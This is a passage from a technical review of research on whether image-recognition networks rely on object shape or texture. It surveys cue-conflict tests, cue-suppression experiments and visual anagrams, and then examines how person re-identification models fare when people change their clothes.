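| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

The network that had classified images mostly by texture classified them mostly by shape when the background was white. When Wolff and Wolff gradually restored the original background, the texture bias returned in proportion. Shrinking the object raised the shape bias further, as they had predicted, because halving an object's width and height reduces its textured area to a quarter but the length of its outline only to half.

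Geirhos and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. In a control experiment with 32 people, they cut the texture to fit the object's silhouette and left the rest of the image white. The CNNs still had a texture bias, though a weaker one. Wolff and Wolff attribute the different outcome to the detail inside the outline. A filled silhouette of a cat loses its eyes, mouth and the line of its legs, whereas style transfer preserves traces of them. Geirhos and colleagues considered the filled silhouettes harder to interpret because these images do not separate shape and texture as clearly.

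The white background also affects the result. It creates a sharp border along the object's outline, which Wolff and Wolff acknowledge strengthens the shape cue. With a landscape background instead, the network chose shape and texture almost equally often. This ResNet-50 probably has no fixed preference that one number could express, since its answers depend on how much of each cue the image contains.

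Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, reached a similar result with a test adapted from child psychology. In the original test, an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, calls it a "dax", and asks which of several other objects is also a dax. One matches the first object in shape and another in texture. For networks, the researchers used sets of three images and compared the responses in the last layer before the labels. They counted the match with responses closer to those for the first image as the network's choice, so every trial gave an answer and the network did not need a label for the object.

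The experiment tested six strengths of background texture, with 33,600 sets of images at each strength. With the full background, ResNet-50 matched images by shape in only 2 per cent of trials. As the background faded to white, the share of shape matches rose for every model, ending slightly above half for ResNet-50 and at 70 to 80 per cent for the vision transformers. A ResNet-50 trained without labels by a method called DINO came close to 100 per cent.

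But an untrained ResNet-50 with random filters also favoured shape quite strongly, so some of this preference may come from the test itself. The shape match had its object in the same place as the first image, so overlapping pixels alone could have made the network's responses to the two images similar. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. The scores then varied more between models but stayed above half. In a last experiment with unfamiliar shapes and textures, shape bias was lower overall, and trained networks showed more of it than untrained ones. The researchers also repeated the background experiment on the networks trained with labels, using the original classification method, and found much the same pattern.

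### Mixed cues and picture icons

Even with the background removed, the texture in these images includes colour and local shape, as Burgert and colleagues point out. In their example, a boat has the texture of chairs, and pieces of chair contours remain visible. A network that classifies the image as a chair may have recognised those contours rather than a surface pattern. Clothing would raise the same difficulty, since a texture taken from a rack of jackets would probably contain lapels and buttons as well as cloth.

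The shape cue is also a doubtful measure of global shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the 16 categories by how often networks recognised their shapes in the cue-conflict images. They compared this ranking with those for plain silhouettes, which show only global shape, and for line drawings, which also show local contours. It mainly matched the ranking for line drawings and did not follow the one for silhouettes. A correlation across 16 categories is rough evidence, but it suggests that a "shape" answer often depends on a stretch of contour rather than the whole outline.

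Lu and colleagues also found that networks with a high shape bias often fail to recognise a whole figure. They tested models on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 images in which the elements of a scene are arranged to form an abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of the images. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images named it in only 14.3 per cent, although such networks are among the most shape-biased on the cue-conflict images. Its internal responses still grouped the pictures mainly by scene. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the shape in 21.2 per cent and GPT-4o in 15.2 per cent, even when prompted to look for it. The ResNet-50 that Lu and colleagues had trained to favour shape most strongly reached 36.2 per cent. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network could pick out a human figure by its overall arrangement, for example when a costume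 covers all the usual details.

Burgert and colleagues also question the human score. The observers answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes of the categories. Someone who noticed both a cat's shape and elephant skin in an image could match the shape to a silhouette, but had nothing to match the skin to. The results from groups given different instructions cannot show whether the icons affected the score, because every group saw the same icons. In their own study, they replaced the icons with written names.

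Some of the difference between people and networks remains when people have to name both cues. Kim and colleagues asked 22 participants for the shape category and the texture category of each cue-conflict image. The participants named the shape correctly in 78 per cent of cases and the texture in 42 per cent, whereas CNNs recognised the textures more often than the shapes. The difference between people's and networks' scores may therefore partly reflect which cue each can recognise at all.

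### What the ratio leaves out

Testing a network on images whose shape and texture conflict shows which cue it follows, but not how much it depends on either in an ordinary photograph, where the two agree. Burgert and colleagues argue that a network may follow a cue because it is conspicuous, even if removing that cue would barely reduce its accuracy, so they measure reliance by suppressing one cue at a time.

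Shape bias also does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both have a shape bias of 80 per cent. The first recognises the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent, so its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2), although it fails on the other 90 per cent of images. The second recognises the shape in 80 per cent of images and the texture in 20 per cent, so its shape bias is 80 / (80 + 20).

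For the same reason, a rise in shape bias does not necessarily mean that a model is using shape better. When Wolff and Wolff reduced the objects from half size to quarter size, ResNet-50's shape answers fell from 50 to 38 per cent. Its shape bias still rose from 87.7 to 89.1 per cent, because its texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture do not count towards shape bias. They made up about a third of ResNet-50's answers on the unmodified images, and Tartaglini and colleagues criticise the procedure for discarding so many trials. In the study by Gavrikov and colleagues, GPT-4V refused to answer the multiple-choice question for 131 of the 1,280 images, and these refusals did not affect its shape bias either. Geirhos and colleagues had noted from the start that both people and networks found a substantial share of the images hard to recognise.

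Kim and colleagues have a further objection to limiting the possible answers. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" as the most probable label for an image, followed by "cat" and "dog", but the test allows only "cat" and "dog". The test records "cat", and the network appears to have recognised a cat's shape even though its top answer was "rabbit". With all 1,000 labels available, ImageNet-trained CNNs recognised on average only 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures in the cue-conflict images, compared with 20 and 30 per cent with the restricted set.

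### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape and texture on separate images. Ten of its 20 ImageNet-based classes have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass and the iPod, and the other ten have a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry, the cheetah and the dishrag. Each class has 300 images, 10 from ImageNet and 290 from the web, for a total of 6,000.

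To make a shape image, the researchers separated the object from its background with a segmentation program, blurred its interior to suppress texture, then extracted the remaining contours and drew them in white on black. This preserved the outline and the larger details inside it. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them so that none of the object's structure survived. People then inspected the results and removed faulty images. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated their main tests without this inspection.

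Of the 88 participants, 66 classified the new images and 22 classified the cue-conflict images. The sample was informal, because the first participants came from around the laboratory and passed the survey on to acquaintances. Participants correctly identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures in the new images. They also agreed with one another more than participants did on the cue-conflict images. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.73 to 0.98 for shape and from 0.29 to 0.80 for texture. CNNs recognised 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures in the new images, compared with 4 and 21 per cent in the cue-conflict images.

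The new score also takes account of near misses. For each image, the researchers find the correct label's position in the network's full ranking of labels, and take its reciprocal. The average over all N shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the same calculation on the texture images gives its texture sensitivity:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + …)

If the correct label ranks first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Simple accuracy would treat second and hundredth place as equally wrong. Kim and colleagues also calculate a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. They report this ratio together with the sensitivities so that a reader can distinguish a network that recognises both cues well from one that recognises neither.

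The table gives some of their results. The last column is the older shape-bias score for the same networks, with restricted labels.

| Network and training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11.3% |
| Inception v3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 50.4% |
| CMT-B, which combines convolution with a transformer | 0.89 | 0.62 | 29.9% |
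| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, blended and partly masked images | 0.85 | 0.68 | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with Stylized-ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 73.8% |

The standard ResNet-50 was almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, although its score on the cue-conflict images suggests a strong preference for texture. CNNs with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape (rank correlation 0.94), and those with smaller ones were more sensitive to texture. BagNet with 9-pixel patches is the extreme case. Kim and colleagues consider receptive field size a plausible cause but do not claim to have proved it. Networks with large receptive fields also tend to be deeper, which could contribute.

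Among the transformers, Swin and CMT were more sensitive to shape than the plain vision transformer. Both combine local features into larger ones step by step, and Kim and colleagues infer that good local processing helps a network recognise shape. They advise against comparing these transformers directly with the CNNs in the table, because the transformers also trained on blended images.

The comparison of training methods covered 32 versions of ResNet-50. Training on blended or partly masked images raised sensitivity to both cues, but the older score hardly changed, and it fell slightly in the example in the table. Adversarial training, which trains a network to resist tiny image changes that would otherwise mislead it, had the opposite effect. The strongest version made ResNet-50 less sensitive to both cues but more than tripled its shape bias on the cue-conflict images. A developer who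 relied on the older score would therefore have chosen the network that was worse at recognising shapes.

The two tests also give different results on whether favouring shape goes with higher accuracy on ImageNet. On the cue-conflict images, favouring texture went with higher accuracy among versions of ResNet-50, but favouring shape did so across different architectures. On the new images, favouring shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the versions of ResNet-50, sensitivity to both shape and texture also rose with accuracy. Reducing a network's numerical precision in steps from 32 bits to 2 lowered its accuracy but raised its older shape-bias score. Its sensitivity to both cues fell, as one would expect from a network that is getting worse at recognising anything.

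Kim and colleagues judged REFINED-BIAS and the older test by whether the results matched their expectations about training methods. They expected four groups of methods to increase the preference for shape and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. Results on the new images matched all five expectations. On the old images, two of the four groups, including the methods designed to teach shape, made no statistically significant difference, while adversarial training made a large one. This is good evidence that REFINED-BIAS is the better test only if the expectations were right, but adversarial training might increase the use of shape in photographs without helping a network read white lines on a black background.

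The new images also contain no conflict between shape and texture, so they cannot show which cue a network would follow if both were present. Shape and texture are tested on different classes, and a network may find hourglasses harder than strawberries for reasons unrelated to its use of shape. The results also depend on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison of training methods on classes without a clearly distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training had a significant effect, but none of the four shape-focused groups of methods did. People in ordinary clothes may be closer to those ambiguous classes than to hourglasses or cheetahs, because their outlines change with posture and dress and the fabrics they wear also cover furniture.

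## Experiments that remove shape or texture

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy the networks lost, which they call reliance. Cue-conflict images can't measure this loss because they show only which cue a network follows.

They report the results as relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images

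A network whose relative accuracy is 80 per cent on images without texture has lost a fifth of its original accuracy. A lower figure means that the network relies more on the removed cue.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues chose 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the greatest confidence. They made four altered versions of each photograph:

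- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the nine patches.
- For local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the 36 patches.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives more weight to neighbours of a similar colour. This smooths faint patterns but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

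Shuffling destroys more local shape when the object appears larger in the image. In a 224-pixel image, the patches are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. Both grids would cut up a face that fills the picture. But a full-length figure as tall as the image has a head only about 30 pixels high, which could fit inside one of the small patches.

Twenty people classified the same images. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, so four people judged each version. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose from a list of written category names or clicked "not clear".

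| Observer or network | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
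| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT, a plain vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin, a transformer | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| DeiT, a transformer | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without global shape, but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. People also did worst without local shape, but kept 76 per cent of their accuracy.

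The same architecture kept 62 per cent without local shape after modern training, which uses a longer schedule and more varied alterations of the training images. ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 per cent. A CNN's design therefore doesn't force it to depend so heavily on local shape. But modern training is not always enough, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did slightly worse than the basic ResNet-50.

The plain vision transformer and the ResNet-50 with modern training had similar results, which is evidence against the idea that transformers inherently rely more on shape. CLIP's results were closest to people's under every alteration except greyscale, where EfficientNet's were marginally closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions makes a network more human-like. But DeiT, which learned without captions, came within three percentage points of CLIP on the local-shape test, so captions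 may add little there.

Part of the difference between networks and people comes from the scoring. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the probability, whereas a person just picked a category. When Burgert and colleagues instead accepted the network's most probable category, the order of the cues stayed the same, but accuracy on images without local shape rose from 28 to 36 per cent for the basic ResNet-50 and from 65 to 75 per cent for ConvNeXtV2, almost the human figure.

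### What shuffling adds and filtering leaves behind

Shuffling an image's patches adds edges that were not in the photograph. Where two patches meet, a dog's leg may end against a piece of sky, and the straight seam may resemble the edge of a box. To find out how much these seams matter, Burgert and colleagues took two-pixel-wide strips along the seams of shuffled images and laid them over the unshuffled originals. The resulting images have the false grid lines, but everything else is in its original place.

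With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54 per cent of its original accuracy, while shuffling the patches reduced it to 7 per cent. Burgert and colleagues infer that the lines cannot explain the whole loss. The lines still account for up to half of it, so the loss after shuffling exaggerates this network's reliance on local shape. The lines also interrupt real contours slightly, so not all of the damage they cause comes from false edges. ConvNeXtV2 gives clearer evidence, because it kept 91 per cent of its original accuracy with the lines and 35 per cent after shuffling, so most of its loss came from moving the patches.

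Part of the benefit of modern training may also come from exposure to such borders. The training recipe included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and so creates similar straight edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between the training and test alterations may have affected their results.

The seams also disturb evidence well away from the lines. A window 33 pixels wide, the size used by the largest BagNet, fits inside a 37-pixel patch at fewer than 2 per cent of its possible positions. Everywhere else it crosses a seam and mixes content from different parts of the object. Shuffling could therefore cause errors even in a network that only added up evidence from small windows, whether that evidence was a contour or a patch of fur. The fall to 28 per cent is good evidence that the basic ResNet-50 needs intact regions of roughly this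 size, but weaker evidence that it needs the contours in them more than the texture.

The bilateral filter has the opposite weakness, because it leaves much of the texture in place. Burgert and colleagues found that 800 filtered ImageNet photographs kept 55 per cent of their local variation in brightness and 49 per cent of their energy in fine detail. A network that keeps 80 per cent of its accuracy "without texture" therefore does so with about half of the texture still present. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of what remains may still look like texture. On clothing, the filter would probably blur a fine knit but leave bold stripes visible, because the stripes have strong edges.

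On the same measurements, shuffled images scored only 18 per cent of the original for shape, so the two alterations were not equally severe. The shape and texture scores are also not directly comparable. The shape score compares edges at matching positions, so it falls when a patch moves, even if every contour inside the patch stays intact. The texture score is capped at 100 per cent, so it does not reflect the fine detail that seams add.

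The difference between 80 and 28 per cent therefore does not measure how much more the network needs local shape than texture. The finding that it needs local shape more is better supported. Burgert and colleagues found similar patterns across datasets when they rotated the patches instead of shuffling them, and when they used a Gaussian blur, which left only about a third of the texture but also damaged more of the shape. They also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet on images with two cues suppressed at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained.

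### Finer labels, medical images and satellite images

The 16 categories are easy to tell apart, and a ResNet-50 could already classify the selected photographs easily. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. The loss from removing texture was nearly twice as large as on the selected photographs. Finer labels are a likely reason, since two breeds of dog may differ mainly in their coats, but the images were also less carefully selected.

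Local shape mattered more than texture for 88 per cent of the 1,000 classes. The network relied unusually little on local shape for zebras, corn and stone walls. It relied unusually heavily on texture for bath towels and on colour for a type of swimsuit. The network therefore does not rely on the same cue for everything made of fabric, and the average over all classes is a poor guide to any one garment.

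Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of satellite or aerial images. Because the number of labels varied, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and performance on the original images scored 1:

relative accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on original images − chance)

The medical networks generally depended most on colour, which helps to distinguish stained tissue and skin conditions. The exception was networks trained on chest X-rays, which are already grey. The networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than those in the other two fields, and also lost accuracy without colour. Many of their labels, such as farmland or a residential area, describe a repeating surface with no characteristic outline. Pretraining on ImageNet made these networks up to 20 per cent less sensitive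 to the loss of texture or colour.

The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences come from the images and labels. Networks that detect people and networks that tell individuals apart may differ just as much in the cues they use.

### When only the outline remains

Burgert and colleagues reject the claim that CNNs are biased towards texture, but their results give little support to the older view that CNNs recognise whole objects by combining their parts. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when a dog's head no longer joined its body, so it barely needed the overall arrangement. But people kept 97 per cent under the same conditions, and they can certainly recognise whole shapes. The test shows that the remaining pieces were usually enough, not that the viewer couldn't use the arrangement. Measuring the ability to use arrangement requires images in which the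 pieces are uninformative.

One approach is to leave only the outline. Geirhos and colleagues made silhouettes and edge drawings from the 160 object photographs later used for the cue-conflict images. For the silhouettes, they filled each object with black and corrected the results by hand, because an automatic fill could not reliably make a car wheel solid but keep the hole in a doughnut. For the edge drawings, they blurred a greyscale copy and traced its edges with a standard program. Ten people classified each set. The networks had matched people on greyscale photographs but fell well behind on silhouettes and further behind on edge drawings, perhaps partly because the style was unfamiliar.

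Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had argued earlier, in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, that networks trained on ordinary photographs develop a human-like sensitivity to shape. Their networks classified coloured line drawings with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, drawings without colour with about 70 per cent, and black silhouettes with about 40 per cent. Silhouettes have no internal detail, so the networks must have used some information about contours to reach even 40 per cent.

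In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tried to find out what kind of contour information the networks use. They gave AlexNet and VGG-19 40 black silhouettes, 20 of animals and 20 of manufactured objects. VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five for 20 silhouettes, 13 of manufactured objects and 7 of animals. AlexNet did so for 15.

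Changing the colours of the silhouettes but not their outlines reduced the number recognised to 7 when the figures were white on black and to 9 when they were red on white. A red cannon, for example, produced the label "fire engine". When Baker and colleagues kept only a thin line around the same silhouettes, VGG-19 recognised 3 of the 40. In a separate set of 40 outline drawings it recognised 2, and its top five labels included "envelope" for 19 of them, probably because a white envelope with black writing also has thin dark marks on a pale surface.

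Photographs of glass figurines gave similar results. They are closer to the training data in that they show real objects with depth and shading, but glass replaces the objects' usual surfaces. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five guesses for 2 of 20 figurines, and AlexNet for none. VGG-19 recognised one glass piano, but when Baker and colleagues tried five others with very similar overall shapes, it recognised none of them.

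Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks recognise distinctive stretches of contour, such as the claw of a hammer, and that this works less well for animals because their contours are too alike. They also consider that an animal's outline changes with its posture. A human outline does too, so if posture makes animal silhouettes harder to recognise, silhouettes of people may also be difficult.

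### Outlines with their parts rearranged

To test this explanation, Baker and colleagues altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local contours but destroyed the overall shape. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge.

VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for five of the six rearranged objects. Ten people, who saw each image for one second and wrote down what it was, correctly identified 28 per cent of them on average. VGG-19 recognised none of the saw-toothed objects, and the correct label ranked 96th on average, whereas another ten people recognised 92 per cent.

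The difference is striking, but the test had only six objects and one network. The teeth also seem to have added a misleading texture as well as removing the smooth contour, because VGG-19 often labelled the jagged shapes as poodles or other curly-haired dogs. The rearranged objects are better evidence that VGG-19 can classify objects without their overall shape. Even so, the average probability of the correct label was more than twice as high for the original silhouettes. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks do not appear to represent global shape at all, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

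Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes more systematically. They cut each animal across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. An animal might then have its hind legs below its head. This preserves nearly all the local contours but disrupts the configuration, the way the parts fit together. According to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, these figures confused people but not the networks.

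*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes two limitations of this method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape has no effect, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in configuration. The first limitation would be a particular problem with people, because someone who faces the camera with their arms at their sides is nearly symmetrical. Researchers would have to use side views or a different rearrangement.

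### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues tested configuration without removing the inside of the object. They used pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces of texture, colour and contour, and differ only in how those pieces are arranged.

They made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written prompt. At every step, the generator estimated the noise in the current picture using a prompt for a wolf, and the noise in the same picture with its patches rearranged using a prompt for an elephant. The program put the second estimate back into the original order, added it to the first and used the sum to update the picture. After many steps, the picture looked like a wolf in its original arrangement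 and like an elephant when rearranged.

The test has 72 pairs from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2 per cent. A network that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same label and score zero. Unlike shape bias, the score does not rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

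Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, the best of which approached the human score. ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent, and a vision transformer trained with ordinary labels scored 23.6 per cent. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned to match images with text, scored 77.8 per cent, although the two transformers had similar accuracy on ImageNet (75.0 per cent for SigLIP and 76.4 per cent for the other). One version of EVA-CLIP, also trained with text, matched SigLIP's score. A version of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, scored 61.1 per cent.

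Doshi and colleagues compared networks with and without training on style-transferred images, with several strengths of adversarial training, and with different limits on how many units could be active. Each method substantially raised shape bias on cue-conflict images but changed the configural score little if at all. Across all 86 networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other.

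A network might solve the anagrams by recognising features where two patches meet, without using the whole arrangement. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNet, which detects features only within small regions of an image. Its three versions got between one and four of the 72 pairs right. This rules out seam features up to 33 pixels wide, but each patch was 64 pixels wide, and a larger feature, such as the join between a head and a neck, would be too large for BagNet to detect.

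In a second test of that possibility, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information in selected layers of DINOv2, a transformer that works on patches 14 pixels wide. When each patch could receive information only from patches up to two steps away, the configural score dropped sharply, especially if the restriction applied to the middle layers. When each patch could receive information only from patches farther away, the score hardly changed. DINOv2 therefore needed information from distant parts of the picture. The low-scoring transformer trained with ordinary labels depended less on this distant information.

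Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal responses to pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made from the same pieces produced the most similar responses. By the last layers, two wolves made from different pieces produced more similar responses than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. In every layer of ResNet-50, sharing pieces made responses more similar than showing the same animal did.

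Some of the difference in scores could come from the style of the pictures. The prompts asked for paintings in black paint on a grey background, a style that may be more common in the web images used to train some networks than in ImageNet photographs. Scoring in pairs also magnifies differences in accuracy. If a network's two answers in a pair were independent, a score of 16.7 per cent would mean it classified about 41 per cent of single pictures correctly, and a score of 77.8 per cent would mean about 88 per cent. ResNet-50 may therefore recognise many of the animals when each picture is scored separately.

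These results fit those of Burgert and colleagues better than they may seem to. CLIP kept 96 per cent of its accuracy after the coarse shuffle, which suggests that it relied little on global shape, but the related networks SigLIP and EVA-CLIP were among the best at using arrangement. People show the same combination, because a capable viewer can use the whole arrangement when nothing else distinguishes two objects and can do without it when a single piece is distinctive enough. Low reliance on global shape is a warning sign only in a network that also fails when arrangement is the only cue, as the basic ResNet-50 largely did.

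None of the object classes listed in these studies is "person". The item closest to a clothed body is a shirt silhouette used by Baker and colleagues. After they rearranged its parts, VGG-19's top five labels included "sweatshirt", "suit" and "bulletproof vest", though not "shirt", while only 20 per cent of the people who saw it for a second recognised it. VGG-19 could evidently identify a garment from stretches of its contour even when they no longer formed the shape of a garment. Because a shirt has no head, hands or legs, the experiment did not test whether VGG-19 would treat a person's outline the same way.

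## Matching people who change their clothes

Person re-identification gives the most direct measurement of how much a model relies on clothing, because researchers can photograph the same person in different clothes. The object experiments had to use style transfer, filters and shuffled patches, since a cat can't be photographed in two kinds of fur. If a model recognizes someone in the same coat but not in a different one, the coat is the most likely cause, because the person has stayed the same. Researchers call this comparison a clothes-changing test.

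### How a model searches for a person

A re-identification model searches for other images of a person without naming them. *What really matters for person re-identification?* (Psalta, Tsironis and Karantzalos, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model converts each image into a vector, a fixed-length list of often about two thousand numbers. The computer then compares the query image's vector with those of all the images in a gallery and sorts the gallery by similarity. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the first image returned shows the right person. On Market-1501, a widely used dataset of 1,501 people seen from six cameras, the standard test runs 3,368 searches through 19,732 gallery images.

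Many systems measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(q, g) = (q₁ g₁ + q₂ g₂ + …) / (length of q × length of g)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers, the first for jacket colour and the second for build. The query shows Anna in a red jacket, with the vector (3, 1). The gallery contains Anna in a blue jacket (−3, 1) and Ben, who has a different build, in a red jacket (3, −1). The similarity is (−9 + 1) / 10 = −0.8 for Anna and (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8 for Ben, so the search returns Ben. The model measured Anna's build correctly both times, but jacket colour outweighed it. If the gallery also contained a picture of Anna in the red jacket, that picture would come first and the search would count as a success.

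### Why same-day photographs reward clothing colour

Qian, Wang and colleagues point out in *Long-Term Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* (2020) that popular datasets such as Market-1501 show each person within a short period on a single day, and therefore in a single outfit. The faces are too small to be useful, so clothing is the most conspicuous way to tell people apart, and it is reliable throughout these datasets.

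Training commonly combines two objectives. One treats each person in the training set as a class and rewards the model for assigning images to the right person. The other, called the triplet loss, compares two images of the same person with an image of somebody else:

loss = max(0, distance to same person − distance to other person + m)

The margin m is a fixed number. Once the other person's vector is farther away than the same person's by at least m, the loss is zero and that set of three images no longer changes the model.

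With a margin of 1, the two-number model from the example satisfies this objective on same-day photographs. Two pictures of Anna in red are at distance 0, and a stranger of the same build in blue is at distance 6, so the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for a stranger with Ben's build in the same red jacket, who is at distance 2. Training on such strangers can make a model use build as well as colour, but only a change of clothes would make it use colour less. If the two pictures of Anna showed her in red and in blue, and the stranger was Ben in red, the loss would be 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. A dataset with one outfit per person never contains those three images.

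### Accuracy before and after a change of clothes

Qian and colleagues collected a dataset called LTCC, for "long-term cloth-changing", from twelve existing security cameras on three floors of an office building. They took 24 hours of video over two months and used a detector to crop out 17,138 images of 152 people. Ninety-one of the people appeared in at least two outfits, some in as many as 14, while the other 61 always wore the same clothes. They labelled every outfit by hand and did not count a new hat, bag or hairstyle as a new outfit.

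PRCC, which Yang and colleagues introduced with their contour-sketch method, has a simpler design. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) report in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* that two of its three cameras recorded people in the same clothes in different settings, and the third recorded them in different clothes on different days. Researchers can therefore compare the effect of changing only the camera with that of changing both camera and clothes. Qian and colleagues object that three cameras offer little variety of angle and lighting, and that PRCC's clothing changes are less drastic than those in their own data.

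On LTCC, the standard test removes gallery images of the person that come from the same camera as the query. The clothes-changing test also removes those in which the person wears the same outfit as in the query. The table gives rank-1 accuracy on both tests for models that Qian and colleagues trained on LTCC. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Standard test | Clothes-changing test | Share of accuracy kept |
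|---|---|---|---|
| LOMO with NullSpace, which uses hand-designed features | 34.8% | 16.5% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.8% | 20.1% | 34% |
| HACNN, a re-identification network | 60.2% | 21.6% | 36% |
| MuDeep, a re-identification network | 61.9% | 23.5% | 38% |
| PCB, a re-identification network | 65.1% | 23.5% | 36% |
| OSNet, a re-identification network | 67.9% | 23.9% | 35% |

Every network lost more than 60 per cent of its accuracy when people changed clothes. The specialised networks beat ResNet-50 by up to nine percentage points on the standard test but by less than four when clothes changed, so most of their advantage depended on people keeping the same outfit. Even Qian and colleagues' method, which they designed to discard clothing information, reached only 26.2 per cent.

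The training set included changes of clothing, since 46 of its 77 people had more than one outfit. When the researchers trained only on those 46, ResNet-50's score on the clothes-changing test rose from 20.1 to 20.7 per cent, OSNet improved by a similar amount, and MuDeep got worse. Qian and colleagues suggest that body shape is too subtle for an ordinary network to extract by itself, and that the training signal is mixed because people often keep part of an outfit. Tops change more often than trousers or skirts, and shoes change least. With only 46 people, the networks may also have memorised outfit combinations instead of learning anything about bodies.

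In another comparison, the researchers trained ResNet-50 to recognise outfits as well as people. This raised its rank-1 accuracy from 57.2 to 63.1 per cent on the standard test, but only from 20.7 to 20.9 per cent on the test in which people changed clothes.

The gap between the two tests still doesn't measure reliance on clothing alone. The clothes-changing test leaves fewer correct images in the gallery, which would lower rank-1 accuracy even for a model that ignored clothing. People who never changed clothes have no correct image left, so the two tests also cover different people. Pictures in different outfits tend to come from different days, when lighting, bags and hair may have changed too. However, the standard test includes some clothing changes, and a test with none would probably give higher scores and a wider gap.

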